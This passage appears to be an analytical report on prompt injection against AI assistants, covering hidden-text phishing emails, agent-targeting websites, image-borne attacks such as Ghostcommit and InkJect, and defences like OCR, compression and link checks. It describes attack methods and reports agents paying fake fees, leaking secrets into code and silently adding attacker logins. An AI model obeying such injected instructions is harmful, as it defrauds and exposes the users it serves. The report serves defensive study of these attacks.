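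Barracuda listed four common ways of hiding such text, none of which uses an image: comments in the email's HTML, styling that makes words invisible, Base64 (an encoding that turns data into a string of ordinary characters) and characters with no width. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that hidden text only matters if the email tool passes it to the model. For example, a tool that extracts only the visible words would drop an HTML comment. Neither Mascellino nor Arntz reports that any assistant obeyed the instructions or that anyone lost money.

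Barracuda profits from concern about such attacks. Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) covers a product the company launched in June, and quotes its chief executive calling email a place where "humans and AI interact". Barracuda's commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the emails exist, but the company didn't say how many it found, which makes their importance harder to judge.

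Before October, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. A month later, *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) described a phishing campaign that warned Gmail users about expiring passwords and also seemed to contain prompts for automated security tools.

Phishers also hide text that contains no instructions. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* describes emails that included an Adidas newsletter or a whole romance novel in a font too small to see. The senders hoped this text would make an AI-based spam filter rate the message as harmless. Wescott, an interviewee, had seen a few dozen unique cases that week but added, "We did not see it work". Barracuda calls this "text salting" and has identified more than 1 million phishing attacks that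 use it, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026). That figure shows how readily criminals hide text in emails, but it isn't a count of prompt injections.

### Websites aimed at AI agents

In July 2026 the cloud security company Zscaler described two web campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The paper lists 11 malicious domains, ten of them connected to one attacker's repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub.

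One of those ten sites posed as documentation for a software library and used keywords to rank higher in search results. Text placed off-screen, along with metadata meant for search engines, told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The page offered payment by card or in cryptocurrency (about 0.0012 ether) and generated a fake key afterwards. Human visitors saw the same payment options. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate, because a few dollars would be unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit.

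The eleventh domain imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told language models to treat the fake site as the official one and to rank it first when someone asked for the DeBank login page or asked whether DeBank was safe. This is close to phishing through a chatbot, since a user who asked an assistant for the real site would get the attacker's address. Zscaler describes no image in either campaign.

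There is no good evidence that either campaign succeeded. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested, so they may have come from an earlier fraud. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an OECD monitoring database, states that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, but its summary is labelled "AI generated" and goes further than Zscaler's findings.

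Zscaler did show that the hidden text could work. It built an agent that could browse and make payments without a spending limit, and ran it on 26 language models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Meta's Llama. No model accepted the fake DeBank site when the real one was available for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other web pages that didn't include the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

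Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates the result of a sandbox test, and ends its post by noting that its own platform detects the threat. But the websites were real, and other firms have reported similar activity. *Fooling AI Agents*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes web-based injections observed in the wild. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

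### Phishing demonstrations on commercial assistants

KnowBe4's *Attackers Can Trick AI Assistants Into Displaying Phishing Messages* (2026) describes a demonstration by Permiso, the security firm behind the ChatGPT demonstration with clickable links. Permiso sent a harmless-looking email with hidden instructions for Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. When the recipient clicked "Summarize", the summary contained an "Action Required" notice that looked like a genuine Microsoft security warning. Permiso also got Copilot to include internal company information, which made the lure more convincing. An assistant with access to someone's files can supply the personal details that the Cornell Tech message lacked.

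An attacker can't read what the user types into the chat, but another firm, Radware, demonstrated a way to obtain it. In Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher*, a hidden prompt made an assistant persuade the user to enter new sensitive information. The information then left the chat encoded in a web address on a server that the researchers controlled. An attacker using this method would not need the user to fill in a form on a fake website.

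Both firms sell security products and staged their own attacks, so the demonstrations are evidence of weaknesses in the assistants, not of criminal use. The attacks also started from hidden prompts like those criminals already put in emails, and didn't need a picture.

### Image files that misled coding assistants

Two demonstrations published in July 2026 used image files to target AI systems that write software and routinely open the files in a project.

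Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes Ghostcommit, an attack by an academic team called the ASSET Research Group. The attacker submits a pull request, a proposal to change a software project. It contains a PNG image with written instructions and a text file with an instruction for coding assistants to treat the image as part of the project's rules. A human reviewer is likely to read the code and skip the image. Later, when a developer gives the assistant an unrelated task, the assistant reads the image, opens files containing passwords or keys, and writes those secrets into the code in disguised form. Anyone who can see the code can then recover them.

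The researchers tried this on three coding tools, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code. With Claude Sonnet, Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets. Claude Code refused with every model they tested, including Sonnet, on the grounds that passing on secrets was inappropriate. So the software around the model, which determines what files to load and what rules to trust, mattered more than the choice of model.

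The security company DeepKeep announced an attack of its own, InkJect, at the start of July. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked for an information page on a website. The model took an image from a public repository, followed the instructions hidden in it, and added a member login system with an administrator account for the attacker. The developer received the page with no indication that the model had changed anything else.

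DeepKeep hid the words either by writing them in white on white or by distorting them so that text-recognition software couldn't read them. It tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article based on DeepKeep's own post, reports that all four followed the instructions in both versions, although they would have refused the same commands as plain text. Davison adds that success rates varied between models but gives no figures, so "all four" may mean only that each model followed the instructions at least once.

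These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped making the attacker's tool calls when the printed words became very faint. DeepKeep's use of older models may fully explain the difference. Its hidden request also suited the task, since many websites have a login page, while Chen and colleagues asked for actions that the models' instructions prohibited. The surrounding software mattered a lot in Ghostcommit, so a list of vulnerable models is of little use unless we know what software they ran in.

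DeepKeep notified OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither Davison nor Antipov reports a reply. The Ghostcommit researchers also informed the affected companies, according to Rankiteo's *'Ghostcommit' hides prompt injection in images to fool AI agents, steal secrets*, and published their proof of concept on GitHub. Malwarebytes reports no response from the companies either. DeepKeep has a commercial interest, and its chief technology officer used the announcement to call for "purpose-built security". The ASSET group is academic, and it found that one product refused every time, a result that a company selling protection would have little reason to advertise.

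As with the phishing image, the victim in both attacks was an honest user. But the harm came from changes to the user's code, and neither attack was meant to make the assistant tell the user something false. Ghostcommit also depended on a text file to make the assistant trust the image. The attacks make it more plausible that a picture could deliver a phishing message through a commercial product, but neither of them did this.

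### No confirmed criminal case with an image

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a confirmed case in which criminals used an image to make a chatbot deceive its user. Criminals may not need images, or they may have used them without anyone noticing.

Attackers have a convincing reason to avoid computed pixels, which take time and equipment to produce and will probably fail on the commercial chatbot the victim uses. A line of hidden text takes almost no effort and can work on many models. But difficulty doesn't explain the absence of printed words, because anyone can type a sentence onto a picture in a minute.

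Attackers can style text in an email or web page so that it is invisible to a person but fully legible to a model. Words in an image have to be faint or distorted to escape notice, and some models then stop obeying them. An image is more useful when the user uploads a screenshot or photograph, because the upload doesn't include the original page's hidden code. Images also become more attractive to attackers if companies follow Barracuda's advice and strip hidden text from emails before an assistant reads them. Criminals have made a similar move before, according to Barracuda, which reports a shift towards stealthier delivery methods, including documents with QR codes, which are pictures that carry a link.

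Ordinary phishing also works well enough that criminals have little reason to experiment. Even the generic emails that Heiding and colleagues sent to their control group drew more than three times as many clicks per person as the highest earlier estimate for a malicious link in a chatbot's answer. Meanwhile, AI has improved phishing emails. Jalal, Ravichandhiran and Dalela (2026) report in *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* that 86% of the phishing attacks observed over six months involved some AI assistance. Their employer, KnowBe4, sells email security and staff training, and "some AI assistance" could mean very little, but criminals can clearly benefit from AI without hijacking the victim's chatbot.

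The weakness of this explanation is that attackers can use ordinary phishing and malicious images together. The emails Barracuda described combined an ordinary lure with hidden instructions, which took almost no extra effort to add, and a picture would be just as easy to include. The success of ordinary phishing is therefore a better explanation for why nobody has built a business on malicious images than for why nobody has tried one.

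Somebody may also have tried this without being noticed. Barracuda and Zscaler could find hidden text because it sits in the code of an email or web page, where a program can search for it. Instructions in pixels are much harder to search for. Victims are unlikely to help uncover such attempts, since hardly anyone in the hijacked-agent experiment worked out what had happened. Arntz quotes the software developer Apollo Raines, who says people in general "haven’t learned to distrust their AI assistant".

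An investigator who learned that a chatbot had sent someone to a phishing site might not suspect an image, because chatbots sometimes invent web addresses and criminals have begun to register them and wait for visitors. KnowBe4's *AI Hallucinations Are Fueling Phishing Attacks* reports that at least one phishing kit, "Montana Empire", includes this technique. To find out whether the image or an invented address was responsible, the investigator would have to ask the same model the same question with and without the original image.

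It is quite possible that a few criminal uses of such images have gone unnoticed. If each use had a 10% chance of becoming publicly known, independently of the others, the chance that seven would all stay unknown would be $0.9^7$, or about 48%. If the chance of discovery were only 1%, there would be about an even chance that 69 uses all stayed unknown. These discovery rates are guesses, and they suit small, separate attacks better than a large campaign, in which thousands of people would receive the same file and complain about the same website. A campaign on the scale of ordinary phishing would probably have come to light.

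## Screening images before the model reads them

A company that runs a chatbot can check or alter every uploaded picture before the model processes it. Most commercial filters look for suspicious text or forbidden subjects, but an image that carries an injection may contain neither. Researchers have tested defences aimed at the injection itself, such as re-encoding the picture to damage pixel changes computed to manipulate the model, looking for signs of tampering, and extracting any printed words to check them.

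### What the usual filters examine

One image altered by Zhang and colleagues shows a wooden pier on a quiet lake, and the user asks about the peak seasons for visiting. A filter that checks the user's message will find nothing harmful, and neither will one that checks the photograph for violence or nudity. The pixel changes matter because of how they affect a particular model, and neither filter measures that effect.

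Most prompt-injection filters are classifiers trained on examples of attacks to tell suspicious text from harmless text. Meta trained Llama Prompt Guard 2 this way on a large collection of known attacks. Groq's *Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists the larger version's input as text, with a limit of 512 tokens. Microsoft's equivalent, Prompt Shields, "scans text", according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, and accepts up to 10,000 characters per prompt. Microsoft's developer documentation also describes a separate shield against indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in third-party documents, emails and web pages, but the description doesn't mention images.

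Microsoft's image filter checks for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model for text and images. It checks images for six kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm and sexual content, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*. Another category, for instructions on illegal acts, applies only to text. A chart of a falling share price fits none of these categories, and even the picture in the arson example shows only a crying child.

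Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) state in *Walking the Embedding Space* that companies' defences against prompt injection examine text but not the pixels of an accompanying image. Their examples are classifiers that detect instructions and filters that measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. This is true of most products, but at least two now screen images for injections.

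Amazon's filter has covered images since March 2025, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's guide *Block harmful images with content filters* explains that developers have to switch image screening on, and that the filter evaluates only the first 100 words of any text in an image. The guide's sample code applies the violence filter to both text and images but the prompt-attack filter only to text, so a developer who copied it unchanged would have no protection against injections in images.

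The 100-word limit could matter for a scanned form or a crowded web page, where an attacker might place the instruction further down, though that may also make it less effective. Chen and colleagues got their best results with the instruction at the top of the image. When it was in the middle, the success rate for tool calls fell from 47% to zero on GPT-5.5 and from 47% to 18% on Claude Opus 4.7. The rate stayed at 63% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker targeting that model would lose much less by avoiding the top.

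Amazon's filter is also designed for attacks by the user rather than by a stranger. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines both jailbreaks and prompt injections as user prompts. For some ways of calling a model, the filter checks only the input that the developer has tagged as the user's. It might still detect a stranger's instruction inside a user's picture, but the guide doesn't discuss that case.

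Google added image screening to its filter, Model Armor, as a preview feature on June 25, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says the filter inspects both the visual content of a picture and any text in it. However, Model Armor doesn't support requests that combine text and an image, the usual form of a question about a picture, so a developer would have to submit the picture separately. It also skips images embedded in files, so it would check the text of a CV in PDF format but not the candidate's photograph, one of the places where Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested hiding an injection.

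Neither guide reports how many injected images its filter catches. Both filters can check printed words, but neither guide suggests that its filter can recognise computed pixel changes.

### Re-encoding and cleaning

Computed pixel changes are fragile because the search adjusts them together, to exact values. An operator can try to break them by slightly altering every image, without having to decide which ones are malicious.

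JPEG compression is the simplest method. It divides a picture into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely because people barely notice them. Much of a faint perturbation consists of fine patterns, so compression can remove it while leaving the lake or the chart recognisable.

Zhang and colleagues tested compression on MiniGPT-4 with images computed to change the tone of its answers. Images meant to produce positive answers did so 44% of the time without compression and 23% with it. Ordinary pictures got positive answers 18% of the time, so compression removed about four fifths of the attack's effect. They didn't compress the ordinary pictures, so the remaining five percentage points may come partly from the compression itself. For negative answers, the rate fell from 33% to 10%, below the 16% for ordinary pictures.

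They also tried a version of the attack that could withstand such treatment. It put the computed pixels in a visible patch and moved the patch around, using a technique from Bailey and colleagues. The table shows how often MiniGPT-4 gave a positive answer.

| Treatment of the picture | Changes across the whole picture | Visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 52% |
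| Random (Gaussian) noise | 66% | 55% |
| DiffPure | 23% | 25% |

Compression had almost no effect on the patch. An attacker who expects compression can also include it in the search to find changes that survive it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a visible patch isn't stealthy and may hide part of the picture, and they leave to future research an adaptive attack that is also hard to notice. JPEG compression may therefore still be useful, since the attacker has to accept either a weaker effect or more visible damage.

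The paper's results for random noise are inconsistent. According to the text, noise worked about as well as compression, and all three treatments blocked the original attack. But the table shows 66% positive answers with noise, which is higher than with no treatment. That figure could be a misprint, but the rate of negative answers also barely changed, from 33% to 32%, and noise had no clear effect on the patch. Until someone repeats the test, it's safer to assume that this kind of noise doesn't help.

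DiffPure uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. It adds enough noise to an upload to mask the perturbation, then uses the generator to remove the noise. This reconstructs the original image without the attacker's exact pixel values. DiffPure was the only treatment that worked against the patch, reducing positive answers from 54% to 25%. Zhang and colleagues write that the patch made the attack more successful against every defence, but their figures for positive answers show a clear increase only with JPEG compression. Adding the patch raised the rate from 23% to 25% with DiffPure and lowered it from 66% to 55% with noise.

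However, DiffPure can reconstruct only the kinds of pictures its generator has learned. Zhang and colleagues warn that other kinds would require retraining, which may not be feasible. A general chatbot gets holiday photographs, X-rays, receipts and screenshots, and a generator trained on photographs might change a digit on a receipt while making the image look more natural. Developers designed these cleaning methods for image classifiers, which only have to name the main subject, so the methods may also remove details that a chatbot needs.

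All these tests used one small model and measured only tone. Compression might work even better against an image that has to make the model write an exact web address, because a single wrong token can ruin the address, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Comparing a picture with altered copies

The operator can also use the fragility of computed pixels to detect them. It makes several altered copies of an upload, for instance by mirroring, blurring or compressing it, and runs the original and the copies through the image encoder. A mirrored photo of a lake still shows a lake, so its vectors should remain similar to the original's. If the upload contains a perturbation that works only in its exact original form, the vectors may change much more.

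The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues averaged it over six kinds of alteration. On MiniGPT-4, the average was 0.860 for ordinary pictures and 0.605 for attack images. On InstructBLIP, the corresponding averages were 0.496 and 0.310. On LLaVA, they were 0.452 and 0.396, and the two groups' scores overlapped so much that Zhang and colleagues doubt the method would work there.

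LLaVA's encoder seems to be the problem, because it produced quite different vectors even for ordinary pictures and their altered copies. An ordinary picture and its mirror image had a similarity of 0.990 on MiniGPT-4 but only 0.322 on LLaVA. The method needs attack images to score lower than ordinary ones, but when the colours were changed, they scored higher on LLaVA (0.407 against 0.337).

Zhang and colleagues did not build a detector from the scores, but their published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how well one would work. Flagging every picture that scores below the average attack image would catch about half of the attack images. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would also flag about 37% of ordinary pictures on LLaVA, 7% on InstructBLIP and almost none on MiniGPT-4. However, the spread reported for MiniGPT-4's ordinary pictures is suspiciously small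 compared with the spreads for most of the individual alterations.

An attacker who knows about the check could try to defeat it by also searching for pixels that keep the vectors stable when the picture is mirrored or compressed. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such an attack, and they call their evaluation of defences preliminary. The check probably can't detect printed instructions, because a photograph with a sentence typed on it contains no delicate pixel pattern that mirroring would disrupt.

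### Extracting the printed words

An operator can use OCR (optical character recognition) to extract the words in an image, then check them like any other text. Invariant Labs' developer documentation includes a rule that extracts the text from each image a user submits, runs a prompt-injection detector on it, and raises an alert if the detector finds anything.

The best recent evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested seven simple defences in September 2026. They reused images they had designed to make GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro call a tool without the user's permission. Three defences used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the words from each image. The main model then received the extracted text along with the user's question and the original image.

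In the first OCR defence, GPT-5-mini left out anything it recognised as an injection. The second did the same but also warned the main model not to follow instructions that appeared only in the picture. The third kept all the text, including any injection, and placed it between two notices that the data was untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions in it.

The other defences were two ways of degrading the picture and two added system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the model. One prompt instructed the model to treat all text in images as data, and the other instructed it to call a tool only when the user explicitly asked for it in the current message. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

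| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Low-quality JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR, injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| OCR, injections removed, with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
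| OCR, all text kept between notices | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Using OCR and keeping all the extracted text between notices gave the best results overall, with 21%, 6% and 5% of attacks still succeeding. This worked better than removing injections from the extracted text, which leaves them in the picture that the main model still receives. Removal also requires GPT-5-mini to recognise the injection first, whereas the notices apply to all the text. And because GPT-5-mini is a vision-language model, a picture might manipulate the screening step too.

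The defensive prompts worked much better on Opus 4.7 and Gemini than on GPT-5.5. The prompt about tools reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 only from 47% to 46%, even though it gave the typical opening of the attack's printed text as an example of what to ignore. Nearly all the images worked on GPT-5.5 again, which shows that few of the original successes were due to luck. Luck could account for part of the improvement on the other two models.

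Microsoft (2025) lists carefully written system prompts and a technique called Spotlighting among its defences. The version of Spotlighting that Microsoft offers developers converts a document into Base64 so that the model treats it as less trustworthy than the user's message. It is off by default, makes documents longer, and occasionally leads the model to mention the encoding in its reply. Microsoft describes the method only for documents, so it has no obvious equivalent for a photograph, although an operator could apply it to text extracted from one.

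Halving the resolution worked best on GPT-5.5, where only 4% of attacks still succeeded, compared with more than half on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This fits the earlier results with small lettering. Blurring a document can also make it illegible for the user's own purpose, and Chen and colleagues didn't report whether the models could still answer the original questions. They also didn't test combinations, such as lower resolution with OCR, which might have worked better than either alone.

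The biggest weakness of these results is that Chen and colleagues prepared every image against a model without defences and never tried an adaptive attack on a defended one. In their other experiments, ready-made wordings from their collection of successful attacks worked 6% of the time on both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and searching against the model itself raised this to 47%. An attacker with access to the defended product could run the same kind of search on it, so 21%, 6% and 5% probably understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. The tests also covered only tool calls, so they don't show how well the defences would keep a phishing link out of an answer.

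### Pictures without words

OCR can't find a perturbation-based injection because the picture doesn't contain it as written text. For the lake photograph, OCR would return no text, so an injection detector would have nothing to examine. An operator who took the empty result to mean the image was safe would pass it to the model.

Giving the main model only the text extracted from an image would keep the altered pixels away from it. That might suit a service that only processes invoices, but a general chatbot couldn't work this way because it has to process photographs to answer questions about what they show.

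OCR also fails when the software can't read words that the model can. In the InkJect demonstration described earlier, DeepKeep distorted its printed instructions so that text-recognition software missed them, but the commercial models still followed them. Extracting the text with a capable vision-language model, as Chen and colleagues did, should miss fewer of these words, but it costs more than OCR software and adds a second model that an attacker can target.

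Since each method misses some images, an operator would have to combine several. Compression or DiffPure would disrupt faint computed changes, and OCR would detect printed words. But a computed patch that survives JPEG compression would also get past OCR. Printed words are the greater danger for the closed models that most people use, so OCR is probably more useful for those. Cleaning the image matters more for a service built on an open-weight model, because an attacker can compute pixels for exactly that model.

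### A million images a day

Even a detector that catches every malicious image can be hard to use if such images are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which ten are malicious, and its detector raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless images. These are invented figures, since nobody knows how many malicious images people upload. The number of false alarms would be

$$999{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000$$

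If the detector also catches all ten malicious images, it raises about 10,010 alarms a day, of which 99.9% are false. More generally, if the detector catches a share $d$ of the malicious images, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{10\,d}{10\,d + 999{,}990 \times 0.01}$$

Even if the screening catches every malicious image ($d = 1$), only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. Better detection can't raise that share, so to make half the alarms genuine, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000, a thousand times lower than in the example.

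A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. Hugging Face reports that Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter for harmful content, catches 41% of harmful cases on single images and raises false alarms on 9% of harmless ones. This is only a loose comparison, because the filter looks for harmful content rather than injections. But at those rates, the service would get about 90,000 false alarms a day and catch four of the ten malicious images. At the 37% rate estimated for the similarity check on LLaVA, it would get about 370,000 false alarms a day.

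Human reviewers couldn't easily check every flagged image. At 30 seconds per image, 10,000 alarms a day would take 83 hours to review. Reviewers could spot legible instructions, but they might mistake a faint perturbation for ordinary compression damage, and they couldn't tell by looking what it would make the model do.

Companies that sell filters already warn about false alarms. Google Cloud lets customers set the confidence threshold at which Model Armor flags content. To limit false alarms, it advises starting with a medium or high threshold for prompt injection, though its guide suggests that the lowest threshold may suit cases where missing an attack would be especially harmful. In May 2026, a month before it added image screening, Google Cloud introduced a new version of its injection filter, trained to reduce false alarms significantly. Microsoft suggests that customers with too many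 false alarms switch from blocking to only recording what the filter detects, which would also let real attacks through.

A larger share of alarms would be genuine where attacks are more common. If one image in a hundred were malicious, as might happen in a mailbox under attack, the same detector would raise about 10,000 genuine alarms and 9,900 false ones per million images. An operator could also reduce false alarms by requiring two different detectors to agree. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their mistakes were independent, only about 100 harmless images a day would set off both. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a noisy or badly compressed photograph could confuse both. A malicious image would also get through if either detector missed it.

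How much harm a false alarm does also depends on how the operator responds. Refusing 10,000 harmless pictures a day would annoy many users, including people who rely on the chatbot to describe what they can't see. The operator could instead compress or clean only the flagged pictures and answer as usual. Most of the affected users would get a slightly less detailed answer, and many wouldn't notice.

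## Checking the answer and the model's internal signals

An operator who can't tell whether an uploaded picture is malicious can still check the model's answer before the user sees it. This works better for arson instructions than for phishing, because arson instructions are recognisably dangerous as text, while a polite sentence with a malicious link can look the same as one with a harmless link. Other defences look for signs of the attack inside the model, so they depend less on the wording of the answer.

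### Filters for harmful answers

A filter that finds nothing wrong with a picture of a crying child may still catch the arson instructions in the chatbot's reply. OpenAI's moderation model has two text categories that fit such instructions. According to OpenAI, "illicit" covers advice on how to commit wrongdoing, such as shoplifting, and "illicit/violent" covers wrongdoing that includes violence. The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* filter lists violent and non-violent crimes among its categories, and arson should fall under one of them.

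The operator has to hold back the answer until the filter has finished. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores together with an answer, but the model still writes the answer as usual, and the developer has to review the scores before showing it. A filter that checks every reply has more than one chance to catch dialog poisoning, because the instruction appears in one reply and the dangerous details in a later one.

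Such filters make mistakes. OpenAI rates its moderation model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a filter catches more harmful texts and flags fewer harmless ones, up to a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content, but only 0.747 on "illicit" and 0.725 on "illicit/violent" text. These scores don't show what share of arson answers would get through, and full instructions are probably easier to recognise than a passing remark.

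A sentence that invites the reader to visit a website for more information about share prices fits none of these categories. To measure the effect of this gap, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, tested ECSO on four open models. ECSO is an earlier defence that asks the model whether its own answer is harmful and generates a new one if it is. Some of the attack images were designed to make the model output harmful instructions, such as a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. Others, called self-interpreting images, were designed to make it add a malicious link to a helpful answer. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

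| Model | Harmful instructions, no defence | Harmful instructions, ECSO | Malicious link, no defence | Malicious link, ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.5% | 10.0% | 87.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 96.4% | 31.8% | 96.8% | 72.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 100% | 53.6% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| LLaVA | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 85.5% |

On three of the models, the harm check stopped many of the harmful instructions but far fewer of the links. On LLaVA it had almost no effect on either, perhaps because LLaVA evaluates its own answers poorly. A separate filter might work better. The link also appeared far more often than in the original experiment with self-interpreting images, where LLaVA included it in 25% of answers, so those earlier rates weren't an upper limit.

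*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same harm check much less effective on Qwen2-VL, where it lowered the success rate of attacks that forced harmful instructions only from 98% to 93%. The difference may come from how success was measured. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used a language model to judge it, whereas Nguyen and colleagues required the answer to reproduce at least 80% of the attacker's text. A regenerated answer that was still harmful but used different words could count as a success under the first method and a failure under the second. If that explains the difference, the table makes the harm check look better than it is.

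### Checking where a link leads

The operator has to check a link's destination to catch phishing. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini does this with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites. Gemini replaces an unsafe link in its answer with the words "suspicious link removed". Microsoft's Copilot Chat checks a link's reputation when the user clicks it (Gandhi, 2025, *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps*). This later check can catch a site that looked harmless when the chatbot wrote its answer but had a bad reputation by the time the user clicked.

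A reputation check can easily miss a new site that nobody has reported, but it should work better against image attacks than against email campaigns. An email scammer can put a new address in the next batch, whereas a perturbation-based injection makes the model write one exact address. To change that address, the attacker has to compute a new picture and get people to upload it. Once the checking service lists the site as dangerous, every copy of the old picture becomes nearly useless.

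An attacker could try to avoid this with a link to a reputable website that forwards the visitor elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) cites such redirects as one reason not to rely on a list of trusted sites. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address appears in an index of public web pages, compiled by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can open the page automatically if the address is in the index. Otherwise, it looks for another site or warns the user that the link is unverified.

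This check works well against data leaks, because an address containing someone's private details is unlikely to be in the index. It is much weaker against phishing, because an attacker can publish the fraudulent page openly and wait for the crawler to find it. OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that it won't try to manipulate the visitor. A related safeguard called Safe Url detects when information from the conversation is about to reach a third party. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

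None of these documents reports how many malicious links the checks catch. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't cover links in Gemini's answers.

### Links the user didn't ask for

Someone who asks what a photograph shows rarely needs a web address. An operator could therefore remove every link from such an answer unless the user had asked for one or the chatbot had found it through a search. This would remove phishing links, even to brand new sites, and any addresses the chatbot had invented.

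Microsoft does something similar when it blocks "certain untrusted links" to prevent data leaks. It classes this as a deterministic defence, meaning it guarantees that a particular attack will fail even if the model obeys the attacker, whereas a probabilistic defence, such as a trained classifier, only makes success less likely. Fixed rules are also quick to change. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google manages its link rules through central settings, so its staff can block a new attack pattern faster than they could retrain a model.

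Copilot Chat no longer removes links that appear in the material it used to write an answer, according to Gandhi. This suggests that it may still remove links that appear in no source, though that is not in the announcement. If an attacker computed an image's pixels to make the model write a particular address, such a rule would catch the address because no document would contain it. An address printed in the picture might count as source material and get through.

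An attacker could get around even a strict rule about links by injecting a telephone number or an instruction to search for a certain company. The spam in the experiments with self-interpreting images recommended a cryptocurrency, which a user could look up without a link.

### Warning the user

When one of Google's defences stops an injection, Gemini shows a security notice with a link to an explanation, so users can watch for similar attacks. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* also advises people not to click links from untrustworthy sources. This advice is hard to apply to a link in Gemini's own answer, because the user sees Gemini as the source.

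Frequent warnings can also backfire. OpenAI notes that false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking. In the experiment with hijacked agents, most people suspected nothing even with the most intrusive alert. Removing a bad link should protect more people than warning them about it.

### Masking the most influential image tokens

Filters and link checks need only the text of the answer, so a developer who rents a closed model can use them. The defences below change the model or its internal calculations, which requires access to the weights. A company that runs its own model has that access, but its customers usually don't.

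Zhang, Ma and colleagues first tested whether an attack depends on the whole image. They used an image that made Qwen2-VL invite the user to download a guide from a malicious website. They replaced a few neighbouring image tokens with zeros, checked whether the attack still worked, and repeated this at every position. Zeroing the tokens made little difference at most positions but sharply reduced the success rate at a few, so the attack depended mostly on a small part of the image.

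The defender doesn't know in advance which part that is. Their method, gradient-guided token masking, therefore gives each image token a score:

$$s_j = \big\|\,\nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2\,\big\|_2$$

Here $e_j$ is the vector for image token $j$, and $h_1$ is the vector in the model's last layer from which it predicts the first token of its answer. The score measures how much the length of $h_1$ would change if the image token changed slightly. The defence sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero, and the model then answers from the rest. In a picture with 256 tokens, it would zero about 13.

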